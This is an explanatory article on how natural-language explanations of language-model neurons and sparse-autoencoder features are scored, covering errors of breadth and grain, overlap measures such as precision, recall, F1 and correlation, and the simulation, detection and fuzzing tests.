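# How to score natural-language explanations of AI models that are too broad, too narrow or at the wrong grain

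## What is being explained, and how an explanation can be partly right

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text through many layers of simple arithmetic. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called its activation. These numbers determine what the model writes next, but nobody can read them directly. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent, and it often produces a plain sentence about some part of a network, such as "this unit fires on mentions of pets". Researchers hope to use such sentences to look for bias or deception in a model, or to edit its behavior. Most of these sentences are partly right, so anyone relying on one needs to know how far it holds and in which direction it fails.

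### Units, and when they fire

A unit is any part of a network whose activity on a given input is a single number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use this broad definition in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because researchers label several kinds of things. The simplest is a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of numbers. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of many neurons, which researchers pick out because the sum seems to rise and fall with some concept.

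Neurons are hard to describe because they usually fire in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work around this problem. An SAE rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, each with a strength of zero or more (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, 2025). Each direction in the set is an SAE feature, and its strength on an input is that feature's activity. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with an SAE for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. It has about 131,000 features, with about 51 active at once on average. In their tests, explanations of SAE features scored well above explanations of neurons.

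A unit fires on an input when its activity there exceeds a threshold, which researchers must choose. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count any activity above zero as firing. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed top share of inputs, such as the 5 percent with the highest activity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) counts a feature as active at all only if its peak activity exceeds 0.1 in Pythia-160M or 100 in Apertus-8B, because activity in the two models is on such different scales.

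The choice of activation threshold can change an explanation's score. Suppose a unit is strongly active on pets and weakly active on farm animals. The label "pets" is correct if the threshold is high but too narrow if it is low, because the unit then counts as firing on farm animals too.

### How a language model writes the label

According to Paulo and colleagues, the public autoencoders for two Gemma models have tens of millions of features, far too many to label by hand. Researchers usually have a language model write the explanations instead. This approach dates from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. When OpenAI announced the work, it published an explanation and a score for each of 307,200 neurons.

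The outline of the standard procedure has hardly changed since. As *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes it, researchers collect texts on which the unit fires and have a language model, the explainer, describe what they share. They then test whether another language model, the scorer, can use the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models each write one-sentence descriptions and test the other's.

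The explainer sees little evidence. In the set-up of Paulo and colleagues, it gets excerpts of 32 tokens, with marks around the words on which the unit fires and the strength of the activity listed after each excerpt. Their prompt includes a worked example with three idioms in context: "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is that the unit responds to common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment. That is a sensible reading of three cheerful excerpts, but they don't show whether the unit would also fire on a gloomy idiom. If it would, the words about positive sentiment make the explanation wrong, and nothing in the excerpts could have revealed the error.

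The explanation therefore depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer is given. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the ten sentences with the highest activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes up to ten of the strongest examples and adds five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activity. Paulo and colleagues compared such choices and found that the strongest examples tend to yield clear labels that miss the weaker cases, while a wider sample sometimes leaves the explainer unable to identify a pattern. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers that predicted well, while random examples led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles that did little better than chance.

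### Four things an explanation can be about

The explanations discussed so far describe what makes a unit fire, but the unit's effect on the model's output may need a different description. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. The two are related, since people write of trade wars and bidding wars, but a label based on only one of them would mislead. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of input.

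In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges the same gap in its own method, using the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and a list of the texts on which it fires cannot show which. Huang and colleagues distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, which means forcing a unit's activity up and watching how the model's text changes.

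Some explanations describe a whole activation at one moment instead of a single unit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use, but it also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. These descriptions run to several paragraphs and make many claims, so they can be partly right in a way that a short label cannot, with some claims true and others false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false claims usually fit the theme. For example, a passage that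 mentions a royal dynasty may produce a claim about a particular king it never names. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading such descriptions for their themes and checking them by other means.

Finally, an explanation can give the reason for something the model did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a small piece of code. The code defines a function with two inputs named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic does not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. The model misstated the range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Their explanation is that the names misled the model. One can test this by editing prompts, without examining the network's internals, and they explicitly say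 they are not offering it as an account of the internal computation.

A good description of an activation does not supply such a reason. Karvonen and colleagues also examined the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produced when an edit to the prompt had changed the model's behavior. The descriptions usually mentioned both what was edited and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases.

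### Too broad, too narrow, or at the wrong grain

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the basic errors with an imaginary unit that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The example also works in text, with a unit that fires whenever a passage mentions somebody's pet, whatever the wording. We can consider four labels for this text unit.

| Label | Verdict | A passage that shows why |
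|---|---|---|
| "dog" | Too narrow | "Her cat sleeps on the stove." The unit fires, and the label does not fit. |
| "animal" | Too broad | "A bear crossed the road." The label fits, and the unit does not fire. |
| "pet" | Right | None |
| "the words dog, cat, puppy, kitten, hamster" | Wrong grain | "He bought a hot dog." A listed word appears, and the unit does not fire. |

An explanation is too broad when it covers inputs on which the unit does not fire, and too narrow when it leaves out inputs on which the unit does fire. For example, the label "bird" is too broad for a unit that fires only on birds in flight, and "pet" is too narrow for a polysemantic neuron that fires on both pets and tax forms. Oikarinen and colleagues say that most real explanations that fail do so in one of these two ways. Bills and colleagues noticed overly broad explanations early in this line of work.

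An explanation is at the wrong grain when it describes the unit at a different level from the one at which the unit works. The list of pet words is at the wrong grain because it describes vocabulary, while the unit in the example responds to what a passage is about. The list would still make few mistakes on ordinary text, since most people who mention a pet use one of those words. But it fails on "Rex wagged his tail at the vet", and a longer list would eventually fail on some other passage. If a unit instead responded to the word "dog" wherever it appeared, including in "hot dog", then "pet" would be the label at the wrong grain.

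A label can be too broad and too narrow at once. "Dogs, wild or tame" includes dingoes, on which the pet unit does not fire, and leaves out cats, on which it does. Real labels often have both faults. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron that GPT-4 had labeled "days of the week" and found that it did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a subtler mismatch in SAE features that seem to detect a word's first letter. They also respond to many words whose second letter it is, and they miss some words that begin with it, such as Indonesian verbs in "ber-" for the letter b. The autoencoder has learned something closer to "the letter is near the start".

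In practice, explanations can also be at the wrong grain. Paulo and colleagues show a feature whose strongest examples led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. But the feature also fires on texts containing "buffet", "rebuffs", the footballer Buffon and the television character Buffy. These words share the letters "buff", not the meaning that the label describes.

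No single level of abstraction is right for every unit. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) lists features from a single layer whose labels range from mentions of the name "Robert" to phrases about assurance and quality control. Researchers therefore give their models opposite instructions, each suited to the units being explained. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) studies features with one activity value for a whole passage of 128 tokens, and prompts the explainer to describe topic, style or intent and not to look for a trigger word. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) grades explanations of features that fire on particular spans of text, and instructs the judge not to reward an explanation that gives only the topic of the sentence.

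All these verdicts also depend on the label having a settled meaning, and it may not be clear, for example, whether a carthorse counts as a pet. Huang and colleagues had this problem with "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. They chose to include both, and remarked that explanations often need to be explained themselves.

### Why one number is not enough

A single score doesn't show whether a label needs to be broadened or narrowed. If a unit fires on mentions of pets, one label might cover only half of those mentions, while another covers all of them plus an equal number of mentions of wild animals. Both labels get the same score on a common measure of overlap, though the first is too narrow and the second too broad. Partial tests are worse because each misses one of these errors entirely. A grader that checks only whether the unit's strongest examples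 fit the label will score "animal" as highly as "pet", and one that checks only whether the unit fires on things that fit the label will score "dog" as highly as "pet".

A score for one object of explanation also does not carry over to another. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore gives the same explanation two scores, one for the inputs that activate a feature and one for the feature's effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise measures a feature's ties to the input and output separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels drawn from the examples that activate a unit most strongly did better on the input test, while labels drawn from the unit's effect on the output did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

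The right way to score an explanation depends on its purpose, and researchers have no common standard. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and choose to judge an explanation by how well it distinguishes texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. That test works for finding passages about pets, but it is the wrong one for someone who wants to stop the model from talking about pets by switching the feature off, because the feature may respond to pets without influencing what the model writes about them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore argue that descriptions meant for steering should start from the feature's effect on the model's output.

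A reader may also want more than accuracy from an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical treatment, accepts that researchers with different goals will weigh the virtues of an explanation differently, but it ranks simplicity and fruitfulness among the most important. A literal account of a network's computation can be causal and falsifiable and still be a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A list of pet words long enough to match the unit on every known text would be poor for the same reason. It would work well enough as a filter, but a reader could finish it without learning that the unit is about pets.

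## Precision, recall and other measures of overlap

An explanation of a unit is also a prediction of when the unit will fire. If the label "pet" is right, the unit should fire on every sentence that mentions a pet and on no others. A researcher who knows which inputs fit the label and which made the unit fire can count how often the prediction holds. Most published scores summarize this count, and the choice of summary determines which errors lower the score.

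### Seven measures and one example

An input is a true positive (TP) if the explanation fits it and the unit fires, and a true negative (TN) if neither happens. It is a false positive (FP) if the explanation fits but the unit does not fire, and a false negative (FN) if the unit fires but the explanation does not fit. Explanations that are too broad produce false positives, and those that are too narrow produce false negatives.

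Suppose the pet unit fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 sentences. The label "animal" fits 10,000 sentences, including all 1,000 on which the unit fires. The label "dog" fits 600, and the unit fires on all 600.

| Label | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| "dog" | 600 | 0 | 400 | 999,000 |

Seven common measures turn these counts into scores, with 1 as the best possible value.

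| Measure | Formula | "animal" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 | 0.6 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.991 | 0.9996 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.995 | 0.8 |
| Correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.31 | 0.77 |

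Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that make the unit fire, and recall is the share of inputs making the unit fire that fit the explanation. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is at most twice the smaller of them, so an explanation with low precision or low recall gets a low F1. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank explanations in the same order.

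Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the explanation gets right. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of non-firing inputs that the explanation leaves out. Correlation measures how strongly fitting the explanation goes with firing. The table gives the formula for yes-or-no values. For graded activity, correlation is the covariance of real and predicted activity divided by the product of their standard deviations.

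The ranking of the two labels depends on the measure. "Dog" scores much higher on F1, IoU and correlation, while "animal" scores higher on recall and balanced accuracy. The balanced accuracy of "animal" is nearly perfect, although the unit stays inactive on nine out of ten sentences that fit the label. Accuracy ranks "dog" first, but both labels score above 0.99. A label that fit no sentence at all would be right about 999,000 sentences, for an accuracy of 0.999, which is higher than that of "animal".

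This happens because the unit fires so rarely. "Animal" produces 9,000 false positives. They outnumber the 1,000 true positives nine to one, so precision is only 10 percent, but they make up less than 1 percent of the 999,000 non-firing sentences, so they barely lower balanced accuracy. This matters a great deal in practice because SAE features are designed to fire rarely. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) gives the same reason for not relying on mean accuracy, and uses F1 instead.

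### Names that change places

A researcher can ask how well the label "pet" predicts the unit's firing, or how well the unit's firing detects pets. Precision under one framing is recall under the other. When the label is the predictor, a sentence about a hamster on which the unit does not fire is a false positive, whereas when the unit is the predictor, a sentence about tax forms on which it fires is a false positive. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first framing simulation and the second classification. They consider the choice arbitrary and note that it has left the literature with conflicting definitions.

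Recent papers use both. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains autoencoders on artificial data with known features, treats each learned feature as a classifier for the true feature it matches best. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise defines precision as the share of the most strongly activating inputs that contain the concept, which is recall by the definitions in the table above.

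The terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" also cause confusion, because interpretability researchers often use them differently from statisticians. In ordinary statistics, sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of true negatives among all negatives. The medical-imaging paper *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses the terms in this statistical sense.

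| Quantity | Name if the explanation predicts firing | Name if the unit detects the concept | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs that fit the explanation, the share on which the unit fires | Precision | Recall | "Sensitivity" of a feature |
| Of the inputs on which the unit fires, the share that fit the explanation | Recall | Precision | "Specificity" of a feature |
| Of the inputs on which the unit does not fire, the share that do not fit the explanation | Specificity | Negative predictive value | None |

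A reader can mistake which error a study has ruled out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and measured what they called specificity for a few of them, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. For each of these features, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activating texts matched the proposed label. The texts that activated a feature strongly all matched its label well. Because every text in the sample activated the feature, the ratings show that the labels are not too narrow for strong activity, but they cannot show whether a label is too broad.

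### Balanced samples hide false positives

Few researchers can judge a million sentences, so many sample equal numbers of firing and non-firing inputs, which makes a rare unit look common. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, the explanation "animal" fits all the firing sentences and only about 9 of the non-firing ones. Its precision is 0.99 in that sample but 0.1 in the whole collection. Weighting corrects the error. Each non-firing sentence in the sample represents 999 in the collection, so the 9 false positives count as about 9,000, which gives an estimated precision of 0.1.

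The difference can be just as large for published figures. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tested explanations on 50 activating and 50 non-activating examples per feature and reported an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. An explanation with those figures would fit about 11 percent of the non-activating examples. If those examples were typical of ordinary text, and the feature activated on one input in 1,000, the explanation's precision on ordinary text would be below 1 percent. The recall figure is more reliable because it depends only on the activating examples. The paper attributes the low recall to explanations that describe the strongest examples and miss weaker ones.

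The area under the ROC curve (AUC), another popular measure, has this weakness whatever the sample. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen firing input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-firing one. When predictions are yes or no and ties count as half, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so "animal" again gets 0.995. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scores its descriptions by AUC, on up to 50 firing examples and 50 random inactive ones per feature. It also runs a stricter test, where the inactive examples are texts that activate a different feature with a similar direction. For a pet unit, these might well include sentences about bears and cattle, where the label "animal" would wrongly predict firing and so get a lower AUC.

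### Two tests for the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues investigated which measures respond to both kinds of error. They observe that almost every published evaluation compares two lists of numbers, where one gives the unit's activity on each input and the other measures how well the explanation fits each input. Evaluations differ in the formula that compares the lists, in the dataset, and in whether they score whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens or pixels. They also differ in the source of the second list, which may be labeled data, human raters, a model's guesses or text generated to match the explanation.

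The researchers fit 19 earlier studies into this scheme, which reveals similarities between methods that look unrelated. Perhaps the most common way to check an explanation is to show people the examples that activate the unit most strongly and ask whether the explanation describes them. In this scheme, that test measures only recall.

Their two sanity tests start from a unit and its correct concept, with a yes-or-no label on every input, then alter the labels and compute the score again. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each positive label with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until the concept covers about twice as many inputs as before. The score should fall in both tests, since the altered labels describe the unit less well.

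To compare measures, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 and report the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if that share is at least 90 percent on both real and simulated units. The real units come from eight settings. Six involve image models, and two involve the final layers of GPT-2 models, where each unit predicts one particular token, so its correct label is known. The simulated units match a concept perfectly, with firing rates from about one input in two down to one in 10,000.

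Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all possible cutoffs for deciding that an input fits. The table gives results for real units, averaged over the eight settings.

| Measure | Missing labels: units with a lower score | Extra labels: units with a lower score | Passes |
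|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |

Correlation no longer passes the extra-labels test when half of the sample consists of the unit's strongest examples, because the result then resembles recall. On such a sample, the score fell for only 60 percent of units. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, fails both tests because most of the inputs it ranks don't activate the unit.

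An ideal unit shows why rarity causes the problem. Suppose the unit fires on a share r of all inputs and its label fits exactly those inputs. Labelling twice as many inputs, including all the original ones, halves precision and leaves recall at 1, so F1 falls from 1 to 2/3. Removing the label from half the original inputs halves recall and leaves precision at 1, so F1 again falls to 2/3. Neither result depends on r. However, when the number of labelled inputs doubles, accuracy falls by only r, and balanced accuracy falls by r / (2(1 − r)). The drop in balanced accuracy is a noticeable 0.056 for a unit that fires on one input in ten, but only 0.0005 for a unit that fires on one in 1,000.

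The real units follow the same pattern. In the two settings with bird pictures, every concept appears in at least 5 percent of the images, and balanced accuracy fell for all units in the extra-labels test. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs in which a single class covers about 0.1 percent of the images. In the classification layer of a model trained on ImageNet, balanced accuracy fell for only 24 percent of units. In the smaller GPT-2 model, it fell for 10 percent.

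The result depends on the choice of threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues tried others besides 0.001, and with a threshold of 0.0001 balanced accuracy fell for nearly every unit of that ImageNet layer. Balanced accuracy therefore does respond to extra labels, but so slightly that a small sample or a few wrong judgments would hide the change. With a lower threshold, it also still fails for rarer units, while F1 changes by the same margin at any firing rate.

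### How far the tests can be trusted

When a real explanation is too broad, the extra inputs it covers are related to the correct ones. A person who writes "animal" for a unit that responds to pets adds bears and flamingos, not random sentences about weather and tax. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the smallest broader category that contains each class in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They also repeated the missing-labels test with real subcategories.

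They describe the results as essentially identical, which is true of the verdicts but not of all the numbers. F1 fell for 100 percent of units with random extra labels and for 99.8 percent with real categories. Balanced accuracy fell for 0 percent of units with random extra labels and for 64.5 percent with real categories, which is still a failure. The share rose probably because many real categories more than double the number of labels. For a class that covers 0.1 percent of the images, by the formula above, doubling the labels lowers the score by half the threshold. A category of four equally common classes would lower it by three times as much, or 0.0015, which is enough to count as a fall but is still small for a label that is wrong three times out of four.

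The pass mark also applies to averages, and results in some settings fall well below it. In the final layer of a network that recognizes scenes, F1 and IoU fell for only 57 percent of units in the missing-labels test, while AUPRC fell for 84 percent. In the two settings with hidden-layer units, where no correct label is known, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, so the results there are not fully independent of IoU, one of the measures being tested. None of the settings includes SAE features, so the case for applying the results to them rests on the arithmetic of rarity, which holds for any kind of unit.

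Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. They give the example of cosine similarity, which passes both but depends on the unit's average activity. That average has no functional meaning because the next layer can cancel it out. When they added 1 to every activity value in one model, cosine similarity almost completely lost its ability to pick out the right explanations. Correlation didn't change because it subtracts the average first.

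Even a measure without such defects treats all errors of the same size alike. Suppose one label for the pet unit leaves out all 100 sentences about hamsters, and another leaves out 100 scattered sentences with unusual wording. With no false positives, both labels have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95, even though only the first has a gap that someone could state and repair. An investigator may also care much more about a false negative than a false positive, which calls for weighting recall above precision.

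### Picking the right label for units with a known function

A second experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues is a stricter test of the measures. They took units whose function is known, such as an image classifier's final-layer neuron for a particular class, and scored every unit against every label in a set that includes all the correct ones. This gave more than a million pairs. A good measure should score the correct pairs higher than the wrong ones. The researchers summarized how well each measure did this by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for random guessing.

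Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.81. Recall scored 0.67, and Spearman correlation only 0.09. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that F1 and IoU score lower than correlation because they reduce activity to firing or not firing. This discards information, and no single threshold suits every unit.

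Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1, although it had failed the missing-labels test. The detailed results show that scores depend heavily on which wrong labels a study includes. In one setting, where all the labels were separate ImageNet classes, recall, precision, accuracy and F1 all scored 0.999, since any of them can distinguish classes such as "violin" and "goldfish". When the researchers added 400 broader categories and units for them, recall fell to 0.08, while precision and F1 fell only to 0.86 and 0.88, and correlation stayed at 0.94. A measure can therefore score very well in a study that doesn't test whether it distinguishes a label from a broader one, such as "dog" from "animal".

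Oikarinen and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this second experiment, because final-layer units may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers usually want to explain. Their recommendation of correlation is still well supported, since correlation did best in the second experiment and passed both sanity tests without the flaw that affects cosine similarity.

### Why precision costs more to measure

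Many studies still measure recall alone, even though F1 and correlation are better, mainly because recall takes less work to estimate. A judge only has to read inputs on which the unit fires, and researchers already have a list of those. To estimate precision, someone has to find the inputs that fit the explanation but leave the unit inactive. In the pet example, a judge reading random non-firing sentences would find one about an animal roughly once every 111 sentences.

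Scoring methods that depend mostly on recall favor explanations that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score. According to the paper, the problem grows with larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific. The paper also describes precision as extremely expensive to evaluate when a model as large as GPT-4 makes the predictions.

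To save computation, the paper replaces English explanations with word patterns. For each text that activates a feature, a program finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activity. It then blanks out each token in turn to see which ones matter. Checking the resulting patterns against large amounts of text takes little computation, so both precision and recall can be measured. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were reliable but incomplete. Another's scored 0.06 and 0.05, so they had missed what the feature does. The method can express only very simple explanations, and would have no pattern for "mentions somebody's pet, whatever the wording".

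Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar shortcut on English descriptions. They built a detector of AI-written text out of SAE features so that a teacher or editor could see why it flagged a document. For some of the features, they asked language models to turn the description into a regular expression, a search pattern that a computer can apply exactly. About half of these descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 above 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, but its result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that its descriptions have both high recall and high precision. When a description is too broad, a teacher may read that the detector reacted to a certain phrase without learning that the feature reacts to it only in some contexts.

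Researchers can also avoid searching for sentences that fit an explanation by having a language model write some and checking whether the unit fires on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* guides the model with 15 activating examples per feature and reports the share of new texts that activate the feature. This share is a form of precision, with the examples used in place of the explanation. In preliminary trials, the new texts activated the feature less often when the prompt also included automated descriptions, as one would expect if the descriptions were broader than the examples.

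Oikarinen and colleagues point out that studies using generated text as the only source of positive labels usually count every other text in the dataset as not fitting, although some of those texts contain the concept too. Because the labels are incomplete, researchers tend to choose measures that missing labels hardly affect, but those measures also fail to detect explanations that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating precision on generated text and recall on real text, then combining the two into F1.

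Better sampling can also make human judgments affordable. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which shows raters the inputs most informative about the score more often and then corrects for the uneven selection. This cut costs about 30-fold compared with sampling inputs uniformly. A statistical model that combines several people's ratings of the same input cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

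No saving of this kind helps with inputs missing from the dataset. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on the name "Tom", but only after the word "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset happens to follow "Hello", the label "the name Tom" has perfect precision and recall, and it scores 1 on all seven measures. The error shows up only when somebody writes a sentence that has "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

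## Scoring by predicting when a unit fires

To compute precision, recall or correlation, someone first has to decide which passages fit the explanation. With millions of features to check, researchers usually leave that to a language model, called the scorer. It reads an explanation and some passages and predicts where the unit fires, and a program compares the predictions with the recorded activity. Most published scores come from one of three versions of this test, called simulation, detection and fuzzing.

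### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 in its work on GPT-2's neurons, using GPT-4 to both write and score the explanations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class. After GPT-4 writes an explanation, a second copy of GPT-4 is given the explanation and a passage, but not the neuron's real activity, and predicts the activity at every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

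*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a faster version in which the scorer does not have to write out its predictions. The prompt contains the whole passage with a blank after each token. At each blank, a program reads the probability the scorer gives each whole number from 0 to 10 and takes the weighted average. If the scorer puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the predicted activity is 4.

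The correlation covers the tokens of all test passages together. It depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves the score unchanged. Distorting the pattern lowers the score, but sometimes only slightly. For example, if the real activity at three tokens is 0, 1 and 2, predictions of 0, 1 and 4 still score 0.96.

Most of the first scores were low. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 percent) had an explanation scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the neuron has no short explanation, or that the scorer is bad at predicting from a good one. Atkinson and Feucht note that larger scorers made better predictions but none had matched human scorers.

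### Choosing passages for simulation

A neuron or feature that fires rarely is hard to test on random text. The pet unit from the earlier examples fires on one sentence in 1,000, so ten random sentences have a 99 percent chance of containing no activity, in which case the correlation is undefined. OpenAI therefore used top-and-random sampling, which mixes the unit's strongest examples with randomly drawn text. Its published test set has ten passages for each neuron, and the first five are the strongest.

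Paulo and colleagues describe this as a way to get a less noisy score with little compute, though it adds some bias. The bias favors labels that are too narrow or too broad. If the five strongest passages for the pet unit are all about dogs, the label "dog" will predict them perfectly, and its score will not drop for missing the cats and hamsters that activate the unit more weakly. The label "animal" will also do well, because the random passages rarely mention animals that aren't pets, such as bears or cows. The extra-labels test exposed this weakness when correlation stopped responding to overly broad labels on samples in which half the passages were top examples.

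OpenAI accepted the bias because many neurons are polysemantic and may have no simple explanation that covers all their activity. Atkinson and Feucht say top-and-random scores were meant to show how well the method would work if researchers found units with a single meaning. Interpreted this way, a high score is evidence about a unit's strongest behavior. OpenAI wrote that a score of 0.8 meant the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", according to GPT-4.

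### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, although an SAE feature is inactive at nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues require only that an explanation separate passages where the feature fires from the rest. They proposed several simpler tests, of which detection and fuzzing are now the most common.

| Method | What the scorer sees beside the explanation | What it answers | Usual grade |
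|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | "Her cat sleeps on the stove." | A number for each token | Correlation |
| Detection | "Her cat sleeps on the stove." | Does the unit fire anywhere in this passage? | Balanced accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | "Her cat sleeps on the [stove]." | Are the marked words the ones on which the unit fires? | Balanced accuracy or AUC |

In detection, the scorer gets five passages at a time and returns a list of ones and zeros. Each passage has the same chance of being a firing one regardless of the others, so the scorer cannot work out the answers by elimination. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages per feature, taking ten of the firing ones from each tenth of the feature's range of activity.

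Sampling the whole range corrects one fault of top-and-random sampling. Explanations written from only the strongest examples tend to miss weaker cases. They scored lower on average in these tests, although they were better at rejecting non-firing passages. Testing on only the strongest examples would have hidden the drop in score.

In fuzzing, the scorer gives the same kind of answer, but about particular words. In the original design, the wrong items are passages on which the unit fires, with marks around randomly chosen words on which it doesn't. For the pet unit, marking "cat" would be right and marking "stove" would be wrong. Detection doesn't show whether an explanation identifies the right words, because a scorer can recognize a passage from its general topic. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work of Paulo and colleagues, recommended using both tests to check that the scorer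 gets its answers for the right reason.

The example that Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate fuzzing contains a partly wrong label. The label describes words for positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". In one test sentence, the marked words are "running backs", a different position, yet the correct answer is yes. A scorer that applied the word "specifically" strictly would answer no and lower the label's score, while a lenient scorer would answer yes and the score would not reveal the error.

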